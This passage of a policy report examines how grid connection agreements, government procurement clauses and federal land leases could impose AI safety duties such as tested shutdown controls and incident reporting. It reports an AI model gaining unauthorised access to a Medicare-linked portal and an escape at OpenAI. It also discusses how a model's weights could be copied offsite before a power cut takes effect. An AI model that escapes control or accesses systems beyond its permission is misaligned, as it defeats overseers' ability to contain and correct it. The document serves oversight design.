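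AT&T responded by requiring a protective device between the line and any outside equipment. Customers had to rent this device from the telephone company, which made rival equipment more expensive. In 1975 the FCC adopted Part 68 of its rules to replace this arrangement, but court challenges delayed full operation until 1977. Part 68 defines harm as electrical danger to telephone workers, damage to network equipment, faults in billing equipment, or worse service for people who are not on the call. Once a manufacturer had tested its product against published limits and registered it, customers could plug it in without AT&T's device.

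Part 68 is still in force, and an industry council now maintains its technical limits. It outlasted AT&T's own barrier because manufacturers could pass the test without a competitor's approval, and because the limits could be updated without reopening the whole rule. Under Part 68, a telephone company may temporarily disconnect equipment that harms the network, but it must warn the customer first where practicable, give them a chance to fix the fault, and explain how to complain to the FCC.

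An AI duty in a grid contract needs the same protections, since a utility might have a financial interest in one data centre or prefer a customer that pays more. The contract should name a measurable harm, use a published test and give the data centre's operator somewhere to appeal. A clause such as "The Customer shall operate its AI systems safely" would give the utility the kind of discretion that AT&T abused.

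### How inverters learned to stay connected

Inverters convert the direct current from solar panels and batteries into the alternating current that a grid uses. The main American standard for connecting them, IEEE 1547, comes from a professional body of engineers that cannot force anyone to follow it. The 2003 version required inverters to disconnect quickly when voltage or frequency moved outside a normal range. This protected repair workers and posed little risk to the grid while there were few solar panels. Once there were millions, a brief disturbance could make a large share of them disconnect at once and turn a small fault into a blackout.

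California changed this through Rule 21, the terms on which its large utilities connect small generators. In 2013, a working group of engineers, utilities and manufacturers began drafting new functions for inverters, including the ability to stay connected through short disturbances. The state utility commission approved the first set in December 2014, and a testing organisation then published a test procedure for them. From September 2017, customers connecting a new solar system had to use an inverter that had passed those tests, and the utility could refuse to let them switch on a system without one. The 2018 revision of the national standard made a similar ability to stay connected mandatory.

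The commission set the requirement for inverters, an independent laboratory tested the product and the utility checked a certificate, so no legislature had to write an inverter law. The same division of work would suit a data centre's shutdown controls.

Fires near power lines in southern California show how much such settings matter. In August 2016 a fire caused faults that made about 1,200 megawatts of solar power stop, mostly because inverters misread the frequency of the grid. Manufacturers and plant owners then changed the settings. When another fire caused similar faults in October 2017, no solar power stopped because of that error, but about 900 megawatts stopped for a different reason that engineers had not yet corrected. These were large solar plants, mostly outside Rule 21.

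A contract can also require a setting that nobody checks. Australia introduced a stricter inverter standard in December 2021, and its market operator later found that installers had set fewer than half of new systems correctly in early 2022. Installers had to select the standard from a menu, and many chose an old one. Drafters who want a safety function to be active should require it as the factory default and have a sample tested after installation.

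### Data centres that disconnected themselves

On 10 July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused six short voltage dips in less than 90 seconds. Roughly 60 data centres switched to backup power, which removed about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid. Voltage and frequency rose, and operators had to adjust equipment to bring the voltage down. NERC, the American grid reliability body, found that some of the backup systems disconnected data centres from the grid after three disturbances in a minute and kept them off until someone reconnected them by hand.

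The data centres endangered the grid because each was protecting its own computers. ECD Online's *Why are large data centres facing new grid connection standards?* (2026) explains that most data centres use inverter-based technology similar to that in many solar and wind farms. In March, before a similar event had occurred in Australia, the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which writes the rules for the national electricity market, proposed connection standards for such sites to deal with this problem. One reason was that network companies might interpret the existing standards differently from one another, according to PV Tech's *Australia's AEMC proposes new standards to prevent data centre blackouts*. A national test would limit each company's discretion, much as Part 68 limited AT&T's.

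Texas Senate Bill 6, enacted in June 2025, covers new electricity users of 75 megawatts or more and lets the state's utility commission choose a lower threshold. Applicants must say whether they have asked for a similar connection elsewhere in Texas, which helps utilities spot projects that may never be built. In an emergency, the grid operator can, after reasonable notice, order certain large users to reduce demand or switch to backup generators. A site that connects after 2025 must also have equipment that lets the utility cut its supply remotely when the grid operator has to impose blackouts.

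The commission's detailed rules were milder than its first draft. DiGangi (2026) reports in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* that in September 2026 the commission dropped a non-refundable fee and gave projects more time to start drawing power. Texas wants the investment, and developers can build in other states, which limits what any one state can demand. Texas would face the same pressure if it were the only state to impose an AI duty.

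The federal government has been trying to set nationwide connection terms. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission, to consider rules for connecting users of more than 20 megawatts. FERC responded in June 2026 by telling regional grid operators to fix their own rules. According to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026), the decision stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted but put the operators on a "short leash". The Department of Energy (2026) still welcomed it. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would impose solutions if the operators failed, "not as a threat, but as a statement of duty" (quoted in *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*, Howland, 2026).

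FERC soon showed that a grid operator's powers have limits too. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, planned to reduce supply to large users that had not brought new generation to match their demand. In October FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory, Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*. The following month PJM proposed to study new power plants and large users in a single one-year review. Other operators' proposals covered flexible demand, new generating capacity and cost transparency, according to Howland (2026) in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*.

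All of these proposals concern electricity or money. If FERC objects when a grid operator reduces supply because of electrical capacity, an operator that reduced it because of a customer's AI model would have an even weaker case. In the United States, a shutdown duty would be safer in the terms a state commission sets for its local utilities.

### Australia's data centre standards

Australia is the clearest current example of a government using grid connections to enforce a wider policy on data centres. *Rule change request* (2026), which proposes new charges and information duties, reports that the country's market operator expects data centres' electricity use to roughly triple by 2030, to 6% of consumption in the national market.

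The Australian Government's *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers*, published on 23 March 2026, sets out five expectations for companies: serve the national interest, add clean energy, use water efficiently, train workers and support local research. It also tells operators to limit physical and digital access to authorised people. That could help to protect model weights, although the document sets no security level and does not cover how AI models should behave. Thomsons points out that the expectations create no legal duty. Federal regulators instead give priority to proposals that match them closely.

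In July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised to make the expectations mandatory as part of new Australian Standards for AI, which he announced with Ayres and Charlton in *AI in Australia's interests*. On 26 August the National Cabinet, made up of the leaders of the federal, state and territory governments, backed the plan. In *Nine governments, one rulebook*, the lawyers Mansour, Webb and colleagues (2026) describe standards for energy, water and land use. Large data centres would have to add at least as much electricity to the grid as they draw from it, pay for their own connections and reduce demand when the grid is under strain. The lawyers expect governments to enforce these duties by requiring data centres to comply before they can get an interconnection agreement.

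New South Wales had already published a plan to do this. Mallesons' *Another big day for data centres…in NSW* explains two of the proposals of 17 August, which would apply to sites of 15 megawatts or more. Network companies would have to use each agreement to require the operator to buy power from new renewable projects and to cut grid demand by 25% for up to two hours. If the state planning department learned that an operator had not bought enough renewable power and had not corrected this, it would tell the network company, which would then reduce the site's capacity. The network company would not have to judge the operator's power contracts itself.

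Reducing capacity is a useful penalty because the network can take away only part of a site's power, such as a tenth. Mallesons also describes a possible scheme in which data centres would compete for grid access. The winners would have to keep the promises they made, and conditions on their access could help enforce "other regulatory requirements". A state could use this scheme to reward applicants that promised a tested AI shutdown.

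The companies that run the networks can act sooner than legislators. Transgrid, which owns the main transmission network in New South Wales, brought its *Network Capacity Allocation Policy* into effect on 14 August, while the national standards were still a plan. The policy covers computer loads and similar users of 30 megawatts or more. A project gets its capacity provisionally when it signs the agreement, and keeps it only if it shows within three months that it has permits, land, finance, major equipment and a construction contract. Transgrid could add a security audit to that list, although it would need a reason related to its network and might need the electricity regulator's consent. Its template for the contract, the *Network Connection Agreement (Negotiated)*, is labelled "Commercial in Confidence", so the final terms may stay private.

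| Place | Sites covered | Duty when the grid is under strain | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 75 MW or more | Reduce demand or use backup; allow remote disconnection in blackouts | State law, with rules adopted in September |
| New South Wales | 15 MW or more | Cut grid demand by 25% for up to two hours | Proposed in August |
| South Australia | 100 MW or more | Vary demand by up to 100% when directed | In the technical regulator's guidelines |
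| Australia as a whole | 30 MW or more | Reduce demand during regional peaks | Proposed; law planned for early 2027 |

National Cabinet's August decision also mentioned conditions "associated with delivering AI training", but Mansour and colleagues could not tell what this meant. In September, PM&C's *Getting it right* (2026), a consultation paper from the prime minister's department, gave more detail in a section on AI training. Its headings cover safety and security, local skills and research, and support for artists and journalists. International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026) reports that companies training large models in Australia would have to meet binding safety and security baselines and tell the federal government about "reportable AI incidents".

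Those proposals still depended on where a company trained its models. The government went further on 10 November, after OpenAI disclosed that in June one of its models had gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that Albanese announced a regulator that would require frontier AI companies to accept independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls and report incidents quickly. Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) adds that the standards would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in the country.

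Australia therefore plans to use grid connections for energy duties and a new regulator for most AI safety duties. This division is sensible because a model running abroad can break into an Australian computer without using Australian electricity. But the government does not expect to legislate until early 2027, and companies are already signing interconnection agreements. An agreement signed this year without a shutdown clause could govern a site for decades.

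### What a power cut would stop

In the Virginia event, about 1,500 megawatts of data centre demand left the grid in little more than a minute, and the computers kept running on backup power. This is the best evidence against calling remote disconnection a "kill switch" for AI, as politicians and journalists sometimes do.

A large data centre typically has batteries that last a few minutes and diesel generators that take over before the batteries run out. Many sites store enough fuel for a day or two. A 100-megawatt site would burn roughly 1.3 million litres of diesel in 48 hours, and the owner could order more. Some sites have their own gas turbines and might run for months without the grid. Owners of training sites may buy less backup because a training run can restart from its last saved state. A power cut would therefore interrupt some runs immediately, but the developer could continue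 them from that saved state in another building.

Meeting the grid duties in Texas and New South Wales does not show that a site has stopped computing. Texas lets a site answer an emergency order by starting its backup generators. New South Wales would not count diesel, but it would accept either batteries or a pause in computing. The network's meter cannot distinguish backup power from a pause because it measures only the power the site draws from the grid. A test of an AI shutdown therefore needs a second set of meters between the backup supply and the servers.

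A model is harder to contain than a generator, because cutting the power works only if nobody has copied the model elsewhere. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up one terabyte. A connection of 100 gigabits per second could send them to another site in 80 seconds, while the backup batteries were still running. One or two servers using about 10 kilowatts each could then run the model, even if training it had required 100 megawatts.

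Cutting the site's data links would do more to contain an escaped model, since a model cannot send itself anywhere or attack outside computers without a connection. It would also cut off customers, even if the servers had their own power. But large data centres buy fibre from several carriers to protect against faults, as Thomsons notes, so no single carrier could isolate the site. An emergency order would have to reach all the carriers at once, ideally before the power went off.

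A sudden cut can also damage the grid. If a utility opened the circuit breakers at a one-gigawatt site without warning, it would cause the kind of disturbance that Virginia's grid operators had to correct. It is safest for the site's operator to stop the computing in stages while the grid adjusts. The utility would then open the breakers only as a last resort, if the owner refused to stop.

Disconnection is most useful against an owner who ignores a shutdown order. The owner might accept a fine for a permit breach as a business cost, but cannot earn much from a site without grid power. The threat works much less well against a model that has already escaped its operator's control, because lost revenue does not deter the model and it may be running somewhere else.

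### Who may give the order

Grid operators can cut off customers to protect the electricity system, and utilities can usually disconnect those whose equipment is dangerous. Neither power covers a model that deceives its users or helps someone write malware. In the United States, the Energy Secretary can issue emergency orders after the President declares a grid security emergency, which includes an imminent cyberattack that could disrupt critical parts of the grid. That law might cover an AI system's attack on power stations, but it would not cover an attack on a hospital unless the attack also threatened the grid.

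Australia's critical infrastructure law reaches somewhat further. According to Thomsons, it covers some data centres and requires them to report cyber incidents to the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency. The deadline is 12 hours for an incident with a significant impact and 72 hours for a less serious one. The law also lets the government intervene. This power would be a more natural basis for an emergency order than a contract with an electricity company, but it covers cyber incidents and not every danger an AI system might pose.

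Many people would object to giving utilities any role, because a grid engineer cannot tell whether a model has escaped or a customer is running an unusual but harmless job. A mistaken disconnection could disable a hospital's records and expose the utility to a large claim for damages. AT&T's history also raises the worry that a network owner might use its judgement to favour itself.

Much of this objection does not apply to the arrangement in New South Wales, because the network company would act on the planning department's finding, just as a bank freezes an account on a court's order without deciding whether its owner is guilty. But this works only if someone competent can give the order. A planning department can check contracts for wind power but cannot investigate a rogue AI agent, and where no AI regulator exists, a cyber agency may be the best substitute. The question the official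 has to decide should also be simple, such as whether the operator has stopped a workload it was legally required to stop.

A clause in an interconnection agreement might read as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

> (a) Before the Facility draws more than 30 MW, and once a year afterwards, the Customer shall show that it can stop all AI computing at the Facility within 20 minutes. An independent inspector shall read the meters between the backup supply and the servers. (b) The Customer shall stop AI computing when the Network orders a stoppage to protect the grid, or when the Designated Official orders one in writing after finding that the Customer has failed to stop an AI workload as the law requires. (c) During the stoppage the Customer shall not use batteries or on-site generators for AI computing. It shall reduce its grid demand by no more than 50 MW a minute. (d) If the Customer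 has not complied within one hour, the Network shall disconnect the Facility. The Network has no duty to judge the Official's order and no liability to the Customer for following it. (e) The Official's order lapses after 72 hours unless the Official renews it with written reasons. The Customer may challenge any order in court.

At the limit of 50 megawatts a minute, a one-gigawatt site takes 20 minutes to stop, so a larger site would need a longer deadline or a faster rate. Paragraph (c) lets the owner keep using backup power for cooling, locks and fire protection. Any hospital systems at the site need separate circuits, because disconnection under paragraph (d) would cut off their grid supply too.

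The second sentence of paragraph (b) is legally the weakest part, because a contract cannot give the official a power that no statute provides. A US state commission should probably leave that sentence out until such a statute exists, and justify the rest by the risk seen in Virginia. The site would then already have the controls, the extra meters and a record of annual tests by the time an AI regulator existed.

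## Procurement clauses and leases of public land

A government department that buys an AI system can set terms as a customer, without the kind of statute a utility commission would need to order an AI shutdown. American agencies already have general power to make contracts, and a supplier that dislikes the terms can decline the sale. A government that leases out land is in a similar position. The most direct American attempt so far to attach AI safety duties to infrastructure was a set of terms for data centres on federal land.

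### How a duty passes down a supply chain

Governments often buy AI systems from companies that did not develop them, so they use flow-down terms to pass a contract's duties along the supply chain. The main supplier, called the prime contractor, must put the same duties in its contracts with subcontractors, and they must put them in theirs. If a subcontractor breaches a duty, the government penalises the prime contractor, which can then claim against the subcontractor.

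Making a prime contractor answer for its subcontractor works badly when the subcontractor is much more powerful. The law firm Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under a draft federal clause of March 2026, the company would have had to certify that its AI provider complied with every term, although it used the provider's model under a standard online agreement that it could not negotiate. The government could have punished the company for something only the provider controlled. A buyer could instead let each provider file one signed statement of compliance that every reseller could rely on.

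The law also limits what the federal government can require of its contractors. In 2022 a federal appeals court found that procurement law probably did not let President Biden require contractors' employees to be vaccinated against Covid-19. As with state purchases, an AI safety obligation is legally safer if it concerns the product being bought.

A procurement clause binds only companies that want the sale, and this is its main practical limit. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to federal agencies for $1. Threatening to withhold payment would have little effect at that price, although the companies presumably hoped agencies would come to depend on their products and pay more later. If no supplier will accept a duty, the government may have to pay for the work itself, as Congress did with FirstNet.

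### What federal AI contracts require

In 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal agencies, issued two memoranda on buying AI. One of them, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), applies to contracts put out to tender from the end of September 2025. Each contract must let the agency test the system regularly, for example every three or six months. An agency running its own tests must use data that the supplier should not be able to see, which makes it harder for the supplier to prepare a model for the test.

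The memorandum sets stricter terms for "high-impact" AI, which includes systems whose output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, human life or critical infrastructure. It encourages, but does not require, agencies to make suppliers return to an earlier version if an update performs badly.

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) followed in December with a different purpose, to carry out President Trump's order against "woke AI", which requires large language models the government buys to be truthful and politically neutral. Suppliers must provide their acceptable use policy, documents describing the model and its known risks, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. Agencies should avoid asking for model weights. In May 2026 the Department of Energy gave its contracting officers,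 including those at its nuclear weapons agency, mandatory procedures for implementing the memorandum.

Neither memorandum applies to national security systems, although the second encourages agencies to follow it for those systems. The military and intelligence uses that could do the most damage are therefore largely exempt from both.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government, has gone further. It published a first draft of an AI clause in March 2026, a second in June and the final text in late September. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", an exception to its own purchasing rules. This allowed GSA to apply the clause from 19 October without finishing a formal rulemaking, but GSA can withdraw it just as quickly.

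| Issued | Duty | Does it concern safety? |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Let the agency test and monitor the system regularly | Yes, along with performance and cost |
| April 2025 | Follow minimum risk practices for high-impact uses | Yes, along with civil rights and privacy |
| December 2025 | Supply a use policy, model documents and a way to report biased answers | Only where the documents describe safety risks |
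| September 2026 | Make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factually | Mostly accuracy and bias |
| September 2026 | Accept automated government tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors | Partly |
| September 2026 | Report a change that weakens "safety guardrails" within seven days | Yes |
| September 2026 | Report a material breach of the clause within 72 hours | Mainly data protection |

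The government can also suspend its use of the model at any time without first proving a breach. This is useful if the model begins to behave dangerously, although suspension does not stop others from using it.

The seven-day duty is the closest these terms come to requiring a safety notice, but it covers only a "material change that materially increases" bias, weakens safeguards or makes the model perform worse. The supplier has to decide what counts as material and can report the change after it has happened. A clearer trigger would be a fall of more than five percentage points on a named safety test.

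The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that the flow-down applies only to subcontractors that handle government data themselves and that design, develop, deploy or operate an LLM that processes it. Suppliers had pressed for this limit. Nvidia's head of external affairs told GSA that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", Will reports. The limit makes sense for a clause meant mainly to protect data, but it leaves a gap in safety. If a contractor downloads a model and runs it on its own servers, the developer never handles government data and so has no duty to report a dangerous fault.

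Suppliers also influenced other parts of the text. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that objected to the June draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final version drops most of the language about ideological bias, exempts AI that contractors use only internally, and caps the decommissioning costs a supplier owes after a termination for cause at 25% of the order's value.

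### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025, Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon. The contract barred the use of Anthropic's model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Early in 2026, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes".

Anthropic argued that its models were not reliable enough to control weapons on their own, and that surveillance law did not yet account for what AI could do. The Pentagon held that Congress and the military decide which operations are lawful, and that a supplier should not have a veto. Both arguments have some force. A general cannot base plans on a product that its maker may restrict during a war, but limiting a product to lawful uses offers little protection if the law does not yet cover a dangerous one.

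Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would label the company a supply chain risk and told military contractors not to do business with it. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours. One supplier's safety limits are weak protection if the buyer can switch to a competitor.

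Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the label was not based on a credible threat and was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government's position in the negotiations, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. Her order permanently blocked the measures but left the Pentagon free to reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

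The second case, which Fortune's *Judge* (2026) describes as narrower, concerned a separate procurement statute and went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. In September that court upheld the Pentagon's label, finding "ample support" for it. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one judge dissented and that Anthropic was considering its options. *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026) reports that the court accepted Hegseth's main point that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

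The two rulings rest on different legal powers, and together they give the buyer the stronger position. Anthropic could refuse to sell on the Pentagon's terms, and Lin's order protects it from a wider campaign of punishment, but the Pentagon can exclude it from military purchases because of the limits the company insisted on.

The dispute also shows that a procurement clause can weaken safety as well as strengthen it. GSA published its first draft clause about a week after the break with Anthropic. The draft would have required suppliers to grant an irrevocable licence for "any lawful" use, according to a Gibson Dunn summary published by PubKGroup. The final clause overrides any supplier policy or terms of service that conflict with it. Drafters of safety clauses should therefore specify in the contract itself which restrictions on use apply and who may change them.

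### Executive Order 14141

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. It told the Defense and Energy departments each to look for at least three federal sites where companies could build frontier AI data centres. A company would own its data centre but lease the land, and the lease would contain duties that no federal law imposed. The order's text, reprinted in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), lists four duties that bear on AI safety or security.

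| Lease duty | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Meet federal standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, including for model weights | Officials still had to choose the standards |
| Sign a memorandum with the AI Safety Institute to support research and evaluations of models at the site | No pass mark and no power to stop a model's release |
| Report investors, and limit the role of anyone the departments consider a security risk | Covers people and money, not how a model behaves |
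| Help the government assess the models' national security implications regularly | Applies only "as appropriate" |

The leases would also have required companies to match their electricity use hour by hour with new clean power, pay all project costs, plan to offer spare computing to small firms, and buy some American-made chips or help qualify them. Applicants had to describe the frontier training they planned at the site.

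The evaluation duty covered every model "developed, acquired, modified, run, or stored" at the site, so it included customers' models as well as the landlord's or tenant's own, which few licence conditions could do. However, the signatory to the memorandum would have been the company that owned or operated the data centre, so if it rented computers to another developer, it would have needed that developer's consent before anyone could test the model.

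Executive Order 14141 told departments to invite proposals by 31 March 2025, and to announce winners and publish a framework for the leases by 30 June. The Energy Department was behind schedule in April, when it asked companies for information about 16 possible sites. On 23 July President Trump revoked the order with a new one on data centre permits (Federal Register, 2025). The next day the Energy Department named its first four sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. There is no public record of any lease signed under Executive Order 14141, so its safety duties appear never to have bound anyone.

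Revoking the order would not have cancelled a lease that a company had signed before July. The duties in the lease would have continued until the two sides agreed to change them or one had a right to end the lease. An incoming government can revoke an instruction to officials in a day, but it usually has to negotiate to change a signed contract.

The July order also made federal land available for large data centres and offered them loans, grants and tax incentives, but it did not repeat the evaluation or model-weight duties. Land records show 35 data centre-related developments under consideration on public land, including 17 campuses, according to DCD's *US considering 35 data center-related developments on public land, land records say*. Each department now decides which AI duties, if any, to put in a lease.

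A department that wanted to impose AI safety duties would have a strong bargaining position on military land. The main leasing statute normally requires leases to let the department revoke them at any time, but the department can omit this term if it decides that doing so serves national defence or the public interest. The tenant will ask for the omission, because banks are unlikely to finance a multibillion-dollar data centre on land the government can take back without cause. The department could agree in exchange for a security audit and access for evaluators, and keep the right to revoke the lease if the tenant breaches those duties.

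### Whether suppliers comply

The best evidence on compliance comes from American defence contractors, whose contracts contain cybersecurity clauses that also bind subcontractors, as an AI clause would. Companies that held sensitive but unclassified military information had until the end of 2017 to meet 110 security requirements. The Pentagon mostly relied on them to assess themselves.

In July 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general reported security failings at nine contractors that auditors had examined. Some had not enforced strong passwords or required a second form of identification. A 2023 report found that similar weaknesses had recurred across five audits since 2018. These findings show that signing a clause did not ensure compliance, but they don't show how many companies broke the rules, because the auditors did not choose a random sample.

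From late 2020, contractors had to give the Pentagon a compliance score between −203 and 110. MORSECorp, a defence technology company in Massachusetts, reported 104. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its real score was −142. MORSECorp did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it.

MORSECorp paid $4.6 million to settle a case under the False Claims Act. The act lets the government recover up to three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment. An employee or other insider can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered.

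| Settlement | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | $9 million | July 2022 |
| Penn State University | $1.25 million | October 2024 |
| MORSECorp | $4.6 million | March 2025 |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | $8.4 million | May 2025 |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | $875,000 | September 2025 |

Whistleblowers started all five cases. An AI clause could also rely on the False Claims Act, because engineers at a developer may know about a concealed incident long before any inspector does. OMB tells agencies to describe their LLM requirements as "material" to payment. This wording helps in a False Claims Act case, but courts also consider whether officials kept paying after they learned of a breach. If they did, the supplier can argue that the requirement was not material.

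The Pentagon eventually stopped relying on self-assessment alone. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification began to appear in contracts on 10 November 2025, and at first it mostly required self-assessments. Many contracts were scheduled to require certificates from outside assessors a year later, almost nine years after the original deadline. A drafter who wants outside audits of AI security should include them in the first version of the clause, since suppliers and auditors will need time to prepare.

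European public buyers can use the EU model contractual clauses for AI, which a group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission published in 2023 and updated in March 2025. The clauses build on terms written by the city of Amsterdam. The version for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk requires the supplier to manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight and accept audits. A lighter version covers other systems. The clauses do not cover payment or liability, so a buyer attaches them to its ordinary contract and has to add its own penalties.

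The model clauses are voluntary, and no published study appears to count the contracts that use them or check whether suppliers comply. Even good clauses may have little effect if cities acquire AI outside the normal purchasing process. Nari Johnson and colleagues interviewed employees in seven American cities and found that this happened often. A department that accepts a free trial, or switches on an AI feature in software it already owns, may never reach the stage where a lawyer would add the clause.

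### A clause that could outlast an administration

Executive Order 14141 was revoked before any company had signed a lease, and GSA can withdraw its clause without a vote. A duty is more likely to survive if it is already in signed contracts, it uses politically neutral language, and removing it would have a downside. A procurement clause might read as follows, with illustrative numbers:

> (a) This clause protects Government data, systems and property. It applies to every AI model the Supplier provides under this contract. (b) The Supplier shall give the Assessor access to each model for 20 working days before the Government first uses it, and for five working days before each new version. The Government may refuse or suspend use of a model that the Assessor finds unsafe for the Government's purpose. (c) The Supplier shall notify the Contracting Officer within 72 hours of learning that such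 a model has accessed a computer system without permission or kept running after an order to stop. (d) Schedule 1 lists every safety restriction on the Government's use of the models. Neither party may add, remove or override a restriction without the other's written consent. (e) The Supplier shall obtain a signed promise from each model's developer to meet paragraphs (b) and (c), whether or not the developer handles Government data. A developer may file one promise with the Government to cover all its resellers. (f) Paragraphs (b), (c) and (e) are material to payment. A senior officer of the Supplier shall certify compliance once a year, and an outside auditor shall check the certificate. (g) The Assessor is the body named in Schedule 2 or any body that takes over its work. If there is none, the parties shall appoint an independent laboratory. (h) This clause remains in force if the Government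 revokes or replaces the policy that led to it. The Government may waive a duty only in a published notice that gives its reasons and states what it received in return.

Paragraph (a) states a purpose that governments of either party are likely to share, and ties the clause to the product. It would not have covered the July 2026 escape at OpenAI, which involved models still in internal testing.

Paragraph (b) assigns the testing to specialists but leaves the decision to the buyer. Five days may be too long to wait for an urgent security fix, so the parties might allow the Government to install such a fix before testing it.

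Paragraph (c) adapts two events from the specimen data centre licence, so the parties do not have to argue over what is "material", as they might under the GSA notice. Paragraph (d) responds to the Pentagon dispute by letting the buyer see every restriction before it signs. The supplier therefore cannot surprise the buyer with a restriction during an emergency, and the buyer cannot later demand "all lawful purposes" under the same contract. A government that wants no restrictions can still refuse to sign.

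Paragraph (e) extends the duties to developers that never handle government data, and spares small resellers from having to negotiate with those developers. It will exclude free models whose developers will not sign anything. A buyer that wants to use such a model could let the supplier accept the duties instead, since the supplier would be running the model.

Paragraph (f) supports a False Claims Act case without relying only on the supplier's word. Paragraph (g) matters because governments reorganise their agencies. The AI Safety Institute named in Executive Order 14141 became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, less than five months after the order.

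Paragraph (h) cannot bind a later government completely. The parties can always agree to change their contract, and federal agencies can usually end a purchase for their own convenience. But a contracting officer generally cannot give up a right the government already holds without getting something in return, such as a lower price. Congress and competitors would learn from the published notice what the government had given up.

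The same clause would suit a land lease with two changes. Paragraph (a) would cover models that anyone trains or runs at the site, as Executive Order 14141 did. Paragraph (b) would give evaluators access without letting the landlord approve each model, because that power could raise the free speech problems of a licensing scheme. A lease may also last for decades, so it needs terms for transferring these duties to an AI regulator once one exists.

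## Making a condition enforceable: reports, bonds, deadlines and penalties

After choosing a duty and an instrument, the drafter must decide who receives the operator's reports and how they are checked. The drafter must also decide what the operator loses if it breaches the duty, whether that loss is automatic or needs an official's decision, and whether anyone besides the granting authority may go to court.

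### Who receives the reports

Where no AI regulator exists, four kinds of body could receive incident reports.

| Recipient | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The granting authority or another existing agency | Can often penalise an operator that sends nothing | Has few staff who understand AI |
| A government AI institute | Can judge how serious an incident is | Usually has no power to penalise anyone |
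| An auditor paid by the operator | Can start quickly and visit the site | Depends on the operator for income |
| An escrow agent | Can hold secrets that the operator would not give a government | Does not read what it holds |

An escrow agent is a neutral company, such as a bank or law firm, that holds something for two parties and releases it after an agreed event. A data centre's owner could deposit a copy of its full logs with the agent every week, and the agent would give them to the authority after a serious incident. The owner would also send the authority a hash of each deposit, which is a short code computed from the file. If anyone later altered the file, the code would no longer match. A matching code would not show that the logs were accurate when the owner deposited them.

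An auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to overlook faults. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. For some factories, they assigned pollution auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. A licence could copy this by making the operator pay a fixed fee to the authority, which would choose the auditor.

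A drafter can also require different reports to go to different bodies. Under the satellite rules the FCC adopted in July 2026, operators send data about their orbits to a military unit, the 18th Space Defense Squadron, and to at least one approved tracking service. They send their twice-yearly safety reports to the FCC itself. A data centre's owner could send a short first notice to the granting authority and the technical report to a government AI institute. The institute would have to agree in advance, because a licence binds only the operator.

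Operators should have to report even when nothing has happened. An official can easily notice a missing quarterly report, but not an incident that an operator has kept quiet about. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is also a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, so an executive who has to sign "no incidents this quarter" has a personal reason to ask the engineers first. The FCC's new rules apply the same idea to deployment deadlines. Within 15 days of each one, an operator must either show that it met the deadline or tell the FCC in writing that it did not.

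### Generators that a drone could see

On 22 September 2026, New Jersey fined the data centre company DataOne $1.07 million for running gas generators without permits at its site in Vineland. The generators were not there when state inspectors visited in December 2025 (Hayes, 2026, *NJ fines data center $1 million for illegally powering facility*). When the inspectors returned on 29 July, they found 62 installed and operating (*New Jersey Fines Vineland Data Center $1.07 Million for Air Pollution Violations*, 2026).

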